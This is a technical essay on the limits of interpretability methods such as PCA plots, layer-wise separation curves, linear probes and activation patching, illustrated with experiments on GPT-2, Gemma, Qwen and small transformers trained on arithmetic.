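Transformers trained to answer questions about English-like sentences had similar biases. The identity of the noun in a given role explained far more of the variance just before the output than whether that noun was singular or plural, probably because there are many possible nouns but number has only two values. Someone looking for grammatical number in a PCA plot of the whole stream should therefore expect the first few components to reflect other properties of the sentence.

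The pattern reversed in some networks. Image classifiers with residual connections gave more variance to shape than to color when each image contained one object, although color was easier to learn. MLPs trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, gave slightly more variance to the hard feature. An analyst therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that it always favors the same kind of feature.

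Looking only at low-variance directions would not help either. In the small MLP, the two outputs depend on at most two directions of the last hidden layer, so nearly all its low-variance directions are irrelevant to the answers. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers often use PCA or clustering to choose what to intervene on. Intervening on a direction found this way can confirm that the model uses it, but can't reveal whether the model also uses directions that PCA ranked too low for anyone to test.

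### GPT-2 with most of its variance intact

A language model can lose most of its predictive ability even when an intervention preserves nearly all of the variance in its residual stream. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 model onto its leading PCA directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

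| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

In the third row, the 512 discarded directions hold only about 0.1% of the variance, but removing them triples perplexity.

Some of the damage may come from projecting in several consecutive blocks, because each later block then receives activations unlike those in training. The experiment also tests text prediction in general, so it does not show that any particular distinction, such as that between singular and plural subjects, lies in the discarded directions.

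Salfati explains the result by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, as in the worked example. But Salfati found that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was about equal across all 768 directions. If it were also equal for every token, importance would be just as concentrated as variance, and keeping 95% of the variance should have done little harm. The sensitivity to each direction probably varies a lot from token to token, so that different directions matter for different predictions. Sensitivity measured with small perturbations may also poorly predict the effect of removing hundreds of directions at once.

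Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared the main directions of variance with the direction that the model's output layer reads for its predicted token. Averaged over depth, the angle between them was 84° to 87° in ten instruction-tuned models, depending on the prompts. This shows that variance is a poor guide to the readout direction. But a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular to any few fixed axes, so the angles are weak evidence for Guda's suggestion that models keep most of their variation away from the readout to avoid interfering with the prediction.

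In Guda's interventions, high-variance and low-variance directions both mattered, which is a more balanced picture than the angles give. Disrupting the directions with the most variance between prompts changed the generated text immediately, and disrupting the next tier changed it several tokens later. The models also needed the many remaining low-variance directions.

### A vision axis that affects text-only answers

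*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* gives an example of a single low-variance direction with a large effect. The researchers tested whether models trained on both images and text use vision-related directions to answer text-only questions. For Chameleon-7B, they subtracted the average embedding of image tokens from the average embedding of text tokens and used the difference as a "vision-language axis". They then deleted each activation's component along this axis while the model answered text questions.

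At layer 5, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a navigation task, which asks whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point. Accuracy on Boolean expressions rose by 5.6 points. The axis accounted for only 0.14% of the activations' variance at that layer. That is about five times the share of a random direction, but far too little for a leading PCA direction.

The amount of energy removed does not explain the effect. In a separate test over layers 0 to 7, the researchers compared the axis with 20 random directions, scaled so that each removed as much energy from the activations as the axis did. Removing the axis hurt navigation 15.2 points more than it hurt Boolean expressions. For the random directions, the average difference was −1.9 points.

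The ablation result is good evidence that the axis affects the model's output, but weaker evidence that it carries spatial information. In other runs in the same paper, the unmodified model answered only 41% and 47% of the yes-or-no navigation questions correctly. A model that had only lost its spatial information would guess and score about 50%, but a 27.6-point drop from a similar baseline would put the score far below that. The ablation probably also disturbed how the model answers, for example by causing answers in an invalid format.

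In Qwen3-VL-8B, another vision-language model, removing such an axis from layers 0 to 8 lowered accuracy on questions about colored objects from 81.3% to 52.7%. None of 100 random directions had a comparable effect at layer 8. Yet a probe that read only this axis at layer 8 distinguished navigation prompts from Boolean prompts with an accuracy of 0.540. Probes on single random directions averaged 0.825, and a probe on the full vector scored 1.000.

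In this comparison, the probe's label was the task, but the researchers think the axis carries something else. Random directions do well because the two tasks use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "and" in the other. Removing the axis from this model also barely affected navigation. So the comparison shows that the causal axis detects the task poorly, but not whether it clearly encodes something else.

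A further test made the comparison fairer. The researchers used only navigation prompts, replayed the movements exactly, and trained probes to predict whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the starting point. Full-vector probes in ten models were right 82.5% to 90.4% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The causal axes were mostly weak predictors of the endpoint, but they may encode some other spatial property that nobody has labeled.

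### Concentration, alignment and semantic location

The same paper proposes three diagnostics to explain why probes and interventions disagree. Concentration is the average share of an activation's squared length that lies along an axis $\hat a$:

$$c=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(h\cdot\hat a)^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right].$$

The average activation can inflate an axis's share of the energy. BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, has a separate axis for each function. The generation axis seemed to hold 47% to 58% of the energy in late layers, but only 0.43% to 3.16% after the researchers subtracted the average. PCA normally subtracts the average too, so it would rank the axis by the smaller figure.

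Alignment is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction that best reveals a feature and the direction the model uses. BAGEL's image-understanding axis was nearly parallel to the first PCA direction, with a cosine above 0.85, and a probe on that axis alone distinguished navigation prompts from Boolean ones about 73% of the time. Removing the axis had no selective effect on spatial tasks. The generation axis was much further from the first PCA direction, with an average cosine of 0.42, but removing it hurt spatial tasks 16.8 points more than control tasks. Deleting the leading PCA directions damaged the control tasks at least as much as the spatial ones, so these directions carried something the model needed for many tasks.

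Semantic location refers to which comparison between inputs reveals the direction the model uses. In Chameleon-30B, a vision-language axis computed from token embeddings had no selective effect in any of 19 tests because the direction was poorly estimated. When the researchers recomputed the axis from real images inside full text-and-image inputs, removing it in the middle layers lowered performance on navigation by 33.2 points more than on Boolean expressions.

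Of the three diagnostics, only concentration can be calculated for a candidate axis without intervening. Calculating alignment requires already knowing the causal direction, and the researchers determined semantic location by testing different axes and measuring the effects. The diagnostics can therefore help explain a disagreement between a probe and an intervention, but they cannot predict one.

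### When the leading directions do affect the output

PCA also often finds directions that work well in interventions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges and colleagues looked for a direction that separates positive from negative movie reviews. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective, tried five methods, including the mean difference, a logistic probe and the first PCA direction, and tested the directions by patching. PCA is a reasonable candidate here because sentiment may well be what varies most at the adjective in a simple review.

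PCA can also pick up language. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, applied PCA to activations from sentences and their translations, which matched in meaning but differed in language. Adding the resulting direction at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B turned English output into Chinese, with 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random change of the same size. In a comparison using interventions of matched size, the PCA direction also switched English to Chinese more often (24.5%) than a standard method based on mean differences (11.2%).

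Srivastav kept the first 150 PCA directions and used the language labels to choose the one that best separated the two languages. That direction could have been far down the list, so a plot of the first two might not have shown the separation. Deleting the direction also had less effect than adding it. When the model was writing Chinese, deletion in early and middle layers changed little. The share of Chinese characters fell sharply only at layer 24, the last, from 89.0% to 17.6%. The model apparently represents the language in other ways too.

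Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, used the leading PCA directions without selecting them by label. They gave Qwen-3-1.7B sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. Predicting the next symbol well requires estimating the current state. The researchers took two sequences that implied different states and replaced part of one sequence's activation with the matching part from the other, using only the first eight of 2,048 PCA directions. In most layers, this moved the prediction toward the one implied by the other sequence.

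The prompts contained only these symbols, so little unrelated variation competed with the estimated state. Even so, eight or nine directions are not always enough. In a process with three states, probes on the first nine directions recovered the state estimate well in early and late layers but less well in between. With 243 directions, recovery was nearly perfect from layer 1 onward. An analyst who saw only the nine-direction result might have thought that the model lost the estimate in its middle layers and computed it again later.

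PCA has had mixed results with broader properties. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a paper on the default persona of chat models, compares the first PCA direction of activations from many roles with an axis based on a direct contrast. Steering along either direction had similar effects in most tests, but in Llama 3.1 70B the PCA direction seemed to capture the assistant persona less well. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses PCA to control how readily models agree with the user. One end of its leading directions favored analytical words, while the other mixed words of agreement, such as "indeed", with unrelated programming terms. The method still needed the part of the activation outside these directions.

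According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, PCA did worse than most other methods in recent benchmarks for steering models and detecting concepts. In tests of locating features, it sometimes beat sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions by reconstructing activations. But it generally trailed simple methods that use labels. This is expected from the variance argument, because labels direct a method toward the class, while PCA finds the class only if it happens to separate along a high-variance direction.

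### What a plot can establish

If two classes form separate clouds in a PCA plot, they are linearly separable in the plotted data, and the separation is unlikely to be the result of overfitting. Unlike a probe's weights, the first two PCA directions do not depend on the labels, so they are very unlikely to separate randomly assigned labels. This no longer holds if the analyst searches many PCA directions for the one that best matches the labels, and the result then needs to be checked on new data. The clouds may also reflect another property that correlates with the class, such as prompt length or wording.

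A plot without separation supports a much narrower conclusion. Suppose the two classes are equally common and have the same average position in the plot. The difference between their means then lies entirely in the remaining directions, where no variance exceeds that of the third PCA direction, $\lambda_3$. A gap of $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert$ between the means creates a variance of at least a quarter of its square along that line, so

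$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert\le 2\sqrt{\lambda_3}.$$

In the worked example, the limit is 1.02 and the actual distance is 1. The plot correctly implies that this distance is small compared with the spread in length and topic, but the readout weight of 20 makes it decisive. The number feature would have to be stored at about −5 and +5 to appear as the second PCA direction, and at about −10 and +10 to appear as the first.

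Two changes to the procedure make a PCA plot that shows no separation more informative. If the sentences come in matched pairs, such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire", the analyst can subtract each pair's average activation from both of its members before applying PCA. This removes whatever the two sentences share, which in the worked example would be all the variation in length and topic. Plotting a single head's output, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did in Gemma 2B, has a similar benefit.

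The analyst can also apply PCA after a component's input weights have been applied to the stream. For an attention head, the analyst normalizes the stream as the model does, multiplies it by $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, and plots the resulting queries, keys or values. For an MLP, the analyst plots the inputs to its neurons. In the worked example, multiplying each coordinate by its readout weight gives variances of 1, 0.25 and 104, so the number coordinate becomes the first PCA direction. If a class is still not visible, there is more reason to doubt that the component uses it, although a head's attention weights depend exponentially on its scores and can amplify even a small difference.

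## What separation curves across layers show

A separation curve can show that a class became linearly decodable between two layers, but not which component made it decodable or whether any later component uses the separation. Much of what the curve shows depends on its height at the embedding, before any layer has processed the input.

### Plain and negated sentiment in Gemma 3 1B

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, plotted two such curves for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 26 layers. The first label was the sentiment of positive and negative adjectives in fixed templates, with 144 prompts for training and 48 for testing. The second was sentiment after negation, with 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts. Here "wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. No sentiment word appeared in both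 training and testing. Leung averaged the residual stream over token positions and trained a linear probe at the embedding and after every layer.

The probe for plain sentiment had an accuracy of 1.000 at the embedding. It stayed there through almost the whole model, apart from dips to about 0.96 to 0.98 in the deepest layers, which amount to one or two errors in 48 prompts. The probe for negated sentiment started at chance:

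| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

It then stayed at 1.000 up to the last layer. (The dip at layer 3 is only five prompts out of 64, so it probably means nothing.)

The first curve is flat because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A probe trained on "wonderful" can classify "glorious" from its embedding alone, even if the test words are kept out of the training set. The negated label is the XOR of the adjective's polarity and the negation, so its two classes have equal means at the embedding, like the classes in the two-neuron agreement example. Some nonlinear step in the first eight layers must therefore have combined the adjective with the negation.

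The curve does not identify that step. Each point is measured after both the attention and MLP sublayers, so either could have caused the rise from 0.73 to 0.88. Averaging over positions also hides where in the sentence the combination happened. A layer can even raise the accuracy without computing anything about sentiment, by removing unrelated variation that hid a weak signal from earlier layers.

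The flat curve is even less informative, because a probe that is already perfect at the embedding cannot improve. The model could build a second, more useful representation of sentiment at layer 12 and the curve would look the same. Leung therefore calls the result a readout rather than a localization, and leaves the choice between components to activation patching.

Leung also trained control probes on shuffled labels. For plain sentiment, the real probe's lead over the control peaked at 0.73, at layer 3. The real probe scored 1.000 there, so the control must have scored only 0.27 on a balanced test, where chance is 0.5. This suggests that the 48 prompts, which were built from a few templates, behave like a much smaller sample. The contrast between the two curves is far too large to be explained by a small sample, but the exact layer at which the second curve reaches 1.000 is less certain.

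A component may play no part in forming a representation even if it is in the layers where the representation forms. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tested 130 "repetition heads", whose attention closely matched a template for repeated items. They were in layers 16 to 35, and the 150 heads that scored highest for the concept in the task were in layers 22 to 39. Template match and concept score were also correlated across heads, so it was plausible that the repetition heads helped form the concept representation. But removing them lowered the model's accuracy without degrading the representation, and removing random heads degraded it more. The repetition heads evidently helped the model answer in some other way, which a separation curve for the concept could not have shown.

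### Peaks, falls and Concept Allocation Zones

The residual stream keeps what a component writes until another component cancels it, so a separation curve that rises should normally plateau afterward. When a curve falls, the model may have canceled the signal or stored it nonlinearly, as in the "country" puzzle. The way the analyst measures separation can also cause a fall.

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured separation curves for seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, in 35 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of texts, one meant to express the concept and one not, and recorded the residual stream at the final token. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the class means at layer $\ell$, and $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ for the covariance matrices within each class, the separation is

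$$S(\ell)=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}.$$

The numerator is the length of the mean-difference vector. The trace in the denominator sums the variance along every coordinate, including those unrelated to the class.

In the example from the discussion of PCA, singular and plural sentences were 1 apart along the number coordinate, and the variances within each class were 100 for length, 25 for topic and 0.01 for number. This gives $S=1/\sqrt{125.01}\approx0.09$, although a linear probe would make almost no mistakes. If a later layer reduced the variance in length to 25 and changed nothing else, $S$ would rise to 0.14, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the model computes grammatical number at that layer. If a layer increased the variance in length instead, the curve would fall even though the classes were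 still as easy to separate.

Henry acknowledges this limit. Two layers with the same $S$ can differ in how well the best classifier would do, and a few coordinates with very large variance often dominate the total in real models. But $S$ needs no training and is easy to compare across layers.

Many of the curves had several peaks. Henry divides each curve at the low points between its peaks and calls each segment a Concept Allocation Zone. The first and last zones extend to the ends of the network, so every layer belongs to some zone. Each concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, the curve for temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12. In GPT-2 XL, a single zone for causation covered all 48 layers, so we learn very little about a layer from knowing that it lies inside a zone.

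When a curve has several peaks, the layer where a concept "forms" depends on which peak the analyst picks. Henry tested whether seven concepts peak in a consistent order across 29 models. Ordering the concepts by their highest-scoring zones gave a median rank correlation of 0.05 between a model's order and the average order. Ordering them by their tallest peaks, on the same data, gave 0.43.

The mean-difference directions at a shallow and a deep peak were quite different, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41 depending on the concept. Henry found no evidence that the shallow peak reflects individual words, as in Leung's plain sentiment, and the deep peak their meaning in context. The cosines between these directions and the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility, were about 0.02 at both peaks. However, this test could miss a link to individual words, because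 even the first layer can rewrite a word's embedding into a different direction.

A curve also measures whatever contrast its examples contain. Human raters checked ten moral valence pairs from a later set, and none passed. Most of the pairs contrasted good with bad, when they should have contrasted morally loaded texts with neutral ones. Such pairs still produce a clear curve, but it measures a different contrast from the one named in the plot's title, and the analyst can't tell this from a good separation score.

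### What happens when one ablates a gentle zone

Henry ranks zones by a score that combines three factors:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\times\left(1+\frac{C}{\bar C}\right)\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}}.$$

Prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of the two low points beside it. $C$ is the share of the variance along the first PCA direction at the peak, and the bars denote averages over all layers. Width is the number of layers in the zone, out of $N$ in the model. Zones that score below 0.05 are "gentle", and ordinary peak detection misses them.

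A gentle zone can have high separation, so gentle zones are not a sample of layers with low separation. Suppose the curve averages 0.80 and has a peak of 0.90 beside a dip to 0.86, in a zone that covers 4 of 24 layers. With average $C$, the score is $(0.04/0.80)\times2\times\sqrt{4/24}\approx0.04$. The zone is gentle because its peak is only 0.04 above the dip, even though its classes are further apart than at most other layers.

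A companion validation paper, whose figures Henry reports, measured how much separation was lost when the concept's mean-difference direction was deleted in these zones. Across 28 models, the loss passed a threshold of 20 percentage points in 98% of gentle zones, compared with 28% of layers more than three layers away from any peak. A search only for prominent peaks would have missed almost all of these zones.

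The size of this contrast depends on the threshold. Gentle zones pass about 1.7 times as often as the distant layers at 5 points, 3.5 times as often at 20 points, and about 20 times as often at 50 points. Since at least 98% of gentle zones must also pass at 5 points, nearly 60% of the distant layers must pass there too. So even far from every peak, deleting the direction usually has a measurable effect on separation.

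The comparison is also partly circular, as Henry explains. Deleting the mean-difference direction at a layer makes the class means equal there by construction, so only a loss of separation that persists to the final layer is informative. The zones were also chosen around peaks in separation, and the comparison layers were chosen to be far from any peak. This choice alone should produce some difference between them in how much separation is lost.

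An ablation that reduces separation may not change the model's behavior, so a pilot experiment measured the effect on next-token predictions. In 27 of 28 models, the effect was specific to the concept direction. But deleting that direction at a peak layer had no more effect on predictions than deleting it at a matched control layer, and this was the only test without the circularity. The ablations therefore support the claim that gentle zones carry some of the separation found later in the network, but they do not show that peaks in the curve mark the layers that matter most to the output.

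Henry was also wrong to predict that the middle of a zone would be the best place to delete a concept. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the concept direction persists after it has formed, so deleting it works about equally well over many layers. A zone's score did not predict the effect of deletion either. Deletion had almost no effect in some higher-scoring shallow zones, but reduced separation by about 30% in some lower-scoring deep ones. The second version of the paper, from August 2026, confirms none of its seven original predictions, whereas the first version counted one as supported and one as partially supported.

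### How the separating direction changes with depth

The curve tracks how far apart the classes are but not the direction in which they differ. Because each layer adds to the stream, the mean-difference direction changes by

$$d^{(\ell)}=d^{(\ell-1)}+\delta^{(\ell)},$$

where $\delta^{(\ell)}$ is the difference between the two classes in the average output of layer $\ell$'s attention and MLP. If $d$ is $(1,0)$ before a layer and the layer adds $(0,2)$, the new direction is $(1,2)$. Its cosine with the old one is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, an angle of 63°. Yet the classes are still 1 apart along the first coordinate, so a probe from the earlier layer could still work. A rotation of the mean-difference direction may mean only that the model has added a second and larger signal.

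In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured this rotation for 17 concepts in 29 models. The cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of a zone averaged 0.285 (an angle of about 73°) and was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. To check for noise, Henry split the set of text pairs in half and estimated the direction on each half. At the peak layer of seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, so sampling error cannot account for most of the rotation. The estimate at the start of a zone is probably noisier than at the peak, which would make the true rotation somewhat smaller than the measured one.

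These figures cover whole zones, each with the peak somewhere inside, so they do not separate the rotation before the peak from the rotation after it. They fit Henry's view that the direction is still changing at the peak and settles afterward. The average cosine between directions at neighboring layers was about 0.70 within zones and 0.83 between the last layer of a zone and the next layer, so the direction changes more slowly at the end of a zone but does not stop changing. The amount of rotation also depends on how finely the method divides the curve, since longer zones leave more room for it.

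If the direction is still changing at the layer where separation peaks, that layer might be a poor place to extract it. Henry compared deleting the direction at each zone's peak with deleting it just after the zone, and the later deletion removed more of the separation at the final layer in 69.2% of cases. However, a later deletion also leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared the layers after each zone with others at similar depth, deleting the direction after the zone removed more separation in only 53.3% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

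An earlier version of this control seemed to favor the layers after each zone in over 90% of cases, but it compared deletions at several layers with a deletion at a single, usually much shallower layer. The corrected result suggests that depth explains most of the advantage and that the layer where the direction settles is not special.

The rotation also affects ablations that use a single direction. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting the estimated direction left the concept as decodable as before (AUROC 0.948 before and 0.95 after), while the same deletion in GPT-2 reduced AUROC from 0.995 to 0.64. Gemma spreads each concept over many more directions, and 250 pairs were too few to estimate the mean difference reliably. Patching whole activations, which needs no estimate of the direction, recovered the concept almost completely.

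### Multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B

Three methods placed the same computation at three different depths in Qwen 2.5 7B, a 28-layer open model. The comparison began with a 2026 post investigating how the model multiplies, for example in "7 × 24 = 168". Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied with patching experiments.

Batson recorded the residual stream over a large set of multiplication prompts, at the tokens from which the model predicts each digit of the answer. The recordings supplied three kinds of patch: the average stream over all prompts with a particular digit in a particular place, the average over all prompts with the same complete answer, and the stream from a single prompt. At layer 20, all three rarely produced the patched-in answer. The probability of that answer rose over layers 22 to 24, at slightly different points for different digits and patches,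 and had leveled off by layer 24.

The second method was the logit lens. It applies the model's final normalization and output matrix $W_U$ to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big).$$

With the logit lens, the probability of the correct digit had barely begun to rise at layer 24, where patches already determined the answer. The logit lens lags because it detects the answer only once the answer is in the format that the output layer uses. Earlier layers can hold the answer in other directions, which the remaining layers then convert. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) used both the logit lens and linear probes on addition in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. There, too, probes could decode the structure of the problem in early layers, while the correct next token was still far from the top of the logit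 lens's ranking.

The third method, tried after Batson replied to the post, was a linear probe for the next digit, trained at every layer. At layer 20 it was right 50.8% of the time, and the correct digit was among its top three guesses in 90% of cases. Batson pointed out that the probe was about as confident at layer 5, and thought it very unlikely that Qwen had done the multiplication so early. Attention had probably carried information about the operands to the final position before any MLP used it, and the probe was using the correlation between that information and the answer. Its accuracy at layer 20 therefore may not mean that Qwen had half solved the problem by then.

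This explanation is plausible because parts of a product are easy to guess. A product is odd only if both factors are odd, so a single threshold on the factors' parities gives the product's parity and rules out half of the possible last digits. The first digit depends mainly on the size of the factors. A probe could combine such clues even if no layer had multiplied the numbers.

A patch that fails at layer 20 shows that the vectors at the patched positions do not yet determine the answer. Qwen may still have done part of the multiplication by then, because a patch can also fail if later attention layers overwrite it, as they may have done with CLS in the counting model.

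The original post used a natural language autoencoder, a much more powerful decoder than a linear probe. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. The descriptions at layer 20 often contained a different multiplication problem whose stated answer had the right digit in the right place. For the 1 in 168, the description included 9 × 12 = 108. The digits matched in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% when the author shuffled the descriptions.

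Since the linear probe reached only 50.8% at the same layer, the describing model probably did some of the arithmetic itself. One reason to doubt this is that when Qwen got a digit wrong, the description contained the same wrong digit in 64% of cases and the correct one in less than 1%. But the describing model started as a copy of Qwen, so it might make the same mistakes. There was also little sign that Qwen relied on what the descriptions expressed. Changing a digit in a description and putting the reconstructed activation back into Qwen made it produce the new digit only about 5% of the time.

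### What a successful probe proves

Batson's argument seems to conflict with a common defense of probes, which is that a linear probe can compute very little, so if it recovers the answer to a hard problem, the model must have done nearly all the computation. Both positions came up in a discussion of a proposed experiment on hidden reasoning. A researcher would train a model to solve the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and fit a probe for the solution. The researcher would then train the model to refuse such questions and check whether the probe could still recover the solution.

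The experiment's proposer said that a working probe would show the model was still solving the problem internally. A critic replied that the activations might contain only something that correlates with the solution.

The proposer's argument is strongest for problems without shortcuts. In one example from the discussion, a probe has to find the remainder when $p$ is divided by 3, where $p$ is the smaller of the two prime factors of a large number $n=pq$. Knowing the remainder of $n$ does not help. If it is 1, both primes leave 1 or both leave 2, and if it is 2, one prime leaves 1 and the other 2. Either way, $p$ is about equally likely to leave 1 or 2. If a probe were nearly always right on new numbers, the model would have to be doing most of the computation needed to factor $n$, even if it never represented that remainder for its own use.

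The knapsack problem is less clear, because choosing the items with the highest value per kilogram often gives a good solution, and a linear probe could approximate this rule if the stream contained each item's value per kilogram. But the rule fails on some problems. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth 9, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth 7 each. Under the rule, the 6 kg item is chosen first, which leaves no room for another and gives a total of 9, while the two lighter items are worth 14 together. A probe that succeeds on problems like this is much better evidence than one that gets most items right on random problems.

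The critic's explanation can also apply to labels that sound like intermediate results. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Yan found that the middle layers expose the sums of individual digits and whether there is a carry. Two digits produce a carry when their sum is at least 10. If the stream holds the value of each digit along its own direction, a linear probe can detect the carry by adding the two values and applying a threshold, even if the model has not added them. A single threshold cannot identify the last digit of the sum, because 3 + 4 and 8 + 9 both end in 7. As in modular addition, a linear probe generally cannot decode this digit from separate representations of the operands, so a probe that succeeds suggests a nonlinear step inside the model.

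For most problems, one can decide between the two views by working out how well the shortcut alone could do. One experiment did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to infer the state of a simulated login system from a list of events. A linear probe found the correct state in 88.6% of cases. In tests where only the order of the events determined the state, it was right 80.8% of the time, while no method that ignores order could exceed 60.4%. The model must therefore have processed the order to some extent. But it did not track the state completely, because the probe could not distinguish two failed attempts from a locked account at any layer.

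The same approach would make the Qwen multiplication curve easier to interpret. An analyst could train a linear classifier on only the digits of the two factors, test it on unseen pairs, and draw its accuracy as a horizontal line across the plot. If the probe's accuracy at layer 5 were near that line, it could be explained without any multiplication by the model. If the curve rose well above the line at a later layer, the model must have processed the factors nonlinearly by then, although it might still have left the last linear step to the probe.

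## When a separable feature is not used

A feature can separate two classes perfectly and still have no effect on the output if no later component responds to the direction that carries it.

### How a feature can be decodable and idle

In the example from the discussion of PCA, the model chose between "is" and "are" using the score $0.1x_1+0.1x_2+20x_3$, where $x_3$ encoded the subject's grammatical number. Suppose the stream also has a fourth coordinate, $x_4$, which is −15 for singular subjects and +15 for plural ones, and has a weight of 0 in the score. Its variance is 225, more than that of any other coordinate, so a PCA plot now shows two separate clouds. A probe on $x_4$ alone classifies every subject correctly as singular or plural, but setting $x_4$ to zero doesn't change any of the model's verb choices.

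Let $M$ be any matrix through which a later component reads the stream, such as a head's $W_Q$ or an MLP's input weights. Moving the stream a distance $a$ along a direction $u$ gives

$$M(h+a\,u)=M h+a\,M u .$$

Ignoring normalization, the direction has no effect if $Mu=0$ for every later component and for the output matrix. This rarely holds exactly in a trained model, because an MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and together they respond at least slightly to almost every direction. In practice, a feature counts as unused if its effect is too small to change the output being tested. The effect is exactly zero for features in the object patches of the counting model after its last attention layer, because no later component uses those patches.

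Some unused features come from the input. For example, a noun's embedding reflects whether the noun is plural, even if the model doesn't use this later. Others are by-products, such as the XORs that ReLU neurons can compute incidentally. Training rewards correct outputs, so it puts little pressure on the model to delete harmless information.

### Base-digit extraction

An unusually complete test of this possibility comes from arithmetic. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to convert numbers between bases one digit at a time. The model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 at the right, and must output

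$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the formula divides 255 by 16 to get 15.94, rounds down to 15, and takes the remainder on division by 16, which is 15. This is correct because $255=15\times16+15$. For $D=2$, 255 has no digit in base 16, so the answer is 0.

They trained three 10-layer models on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The test used combinations of number and base that were absent from training, and the models got 99.83% of the answers exactly right on average. In the test prompts, the digit position comes after the number and the base, so attention can bring information about both to its token. Linear probes then found every quantity in the formula:

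| Quantity | Where probes read it best | $R^2$ | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $B^D$ | Digit-position token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | Digit-position token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | Digit-position token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Darade and Thorat tested whether the model computes the quotient at the digit-position token and then sends it to the output positions, as these results suggest. They first masked the attention from the output positions to that token. Masking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Masking it only from layer 2 onward left accuracy at 91%, while including layer 1 reduced it to 35%. So the output positions get most of the information they use from the token in layer 1, before the quotient is most decodable. However, the quotient is already highly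 decodable by then, so the timing alone does not show what that information is.

In the decisive experiment, Darade and Thorat paired each test prompt with donor prompts that had a different answer and differed from it only in $N$, only in $B$ or only in $D$. At every layer, they replaced the digit-position token's keys and values with those from the donor's run, but only for attention from the output positions. They left the rest of the run unchanged. For the example above, a donor with $N=100$ would have a quotient of 6.25 and an answer of 06. A model that took the quotient from this token should then switch its answer from 15 to 06.

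| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Base $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore get from this token which digit to report, but nothing about the number or the base that affects the answer, although a probe can read the quotient there. The patch left other routes from the number and the base intact, so a quotient from the donor would have conflicted with the information from those routes. But if the output positions had combined the two sources, at least some answers should have changed.

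Two controls help explain the high probe scores. In the last column of the probe table, a linear regression on the three raw inputs does much worse than the probes. This is a fairly weak baseline, because the model receives each digit as a separate token and can therefore give each digit its own direction. As a more informative control, Darade and Thorat probed networks with the same architecture but random initial weights. They could already decode the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree, in some cases almost as well as after training. For the quotients at the digit-position token, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

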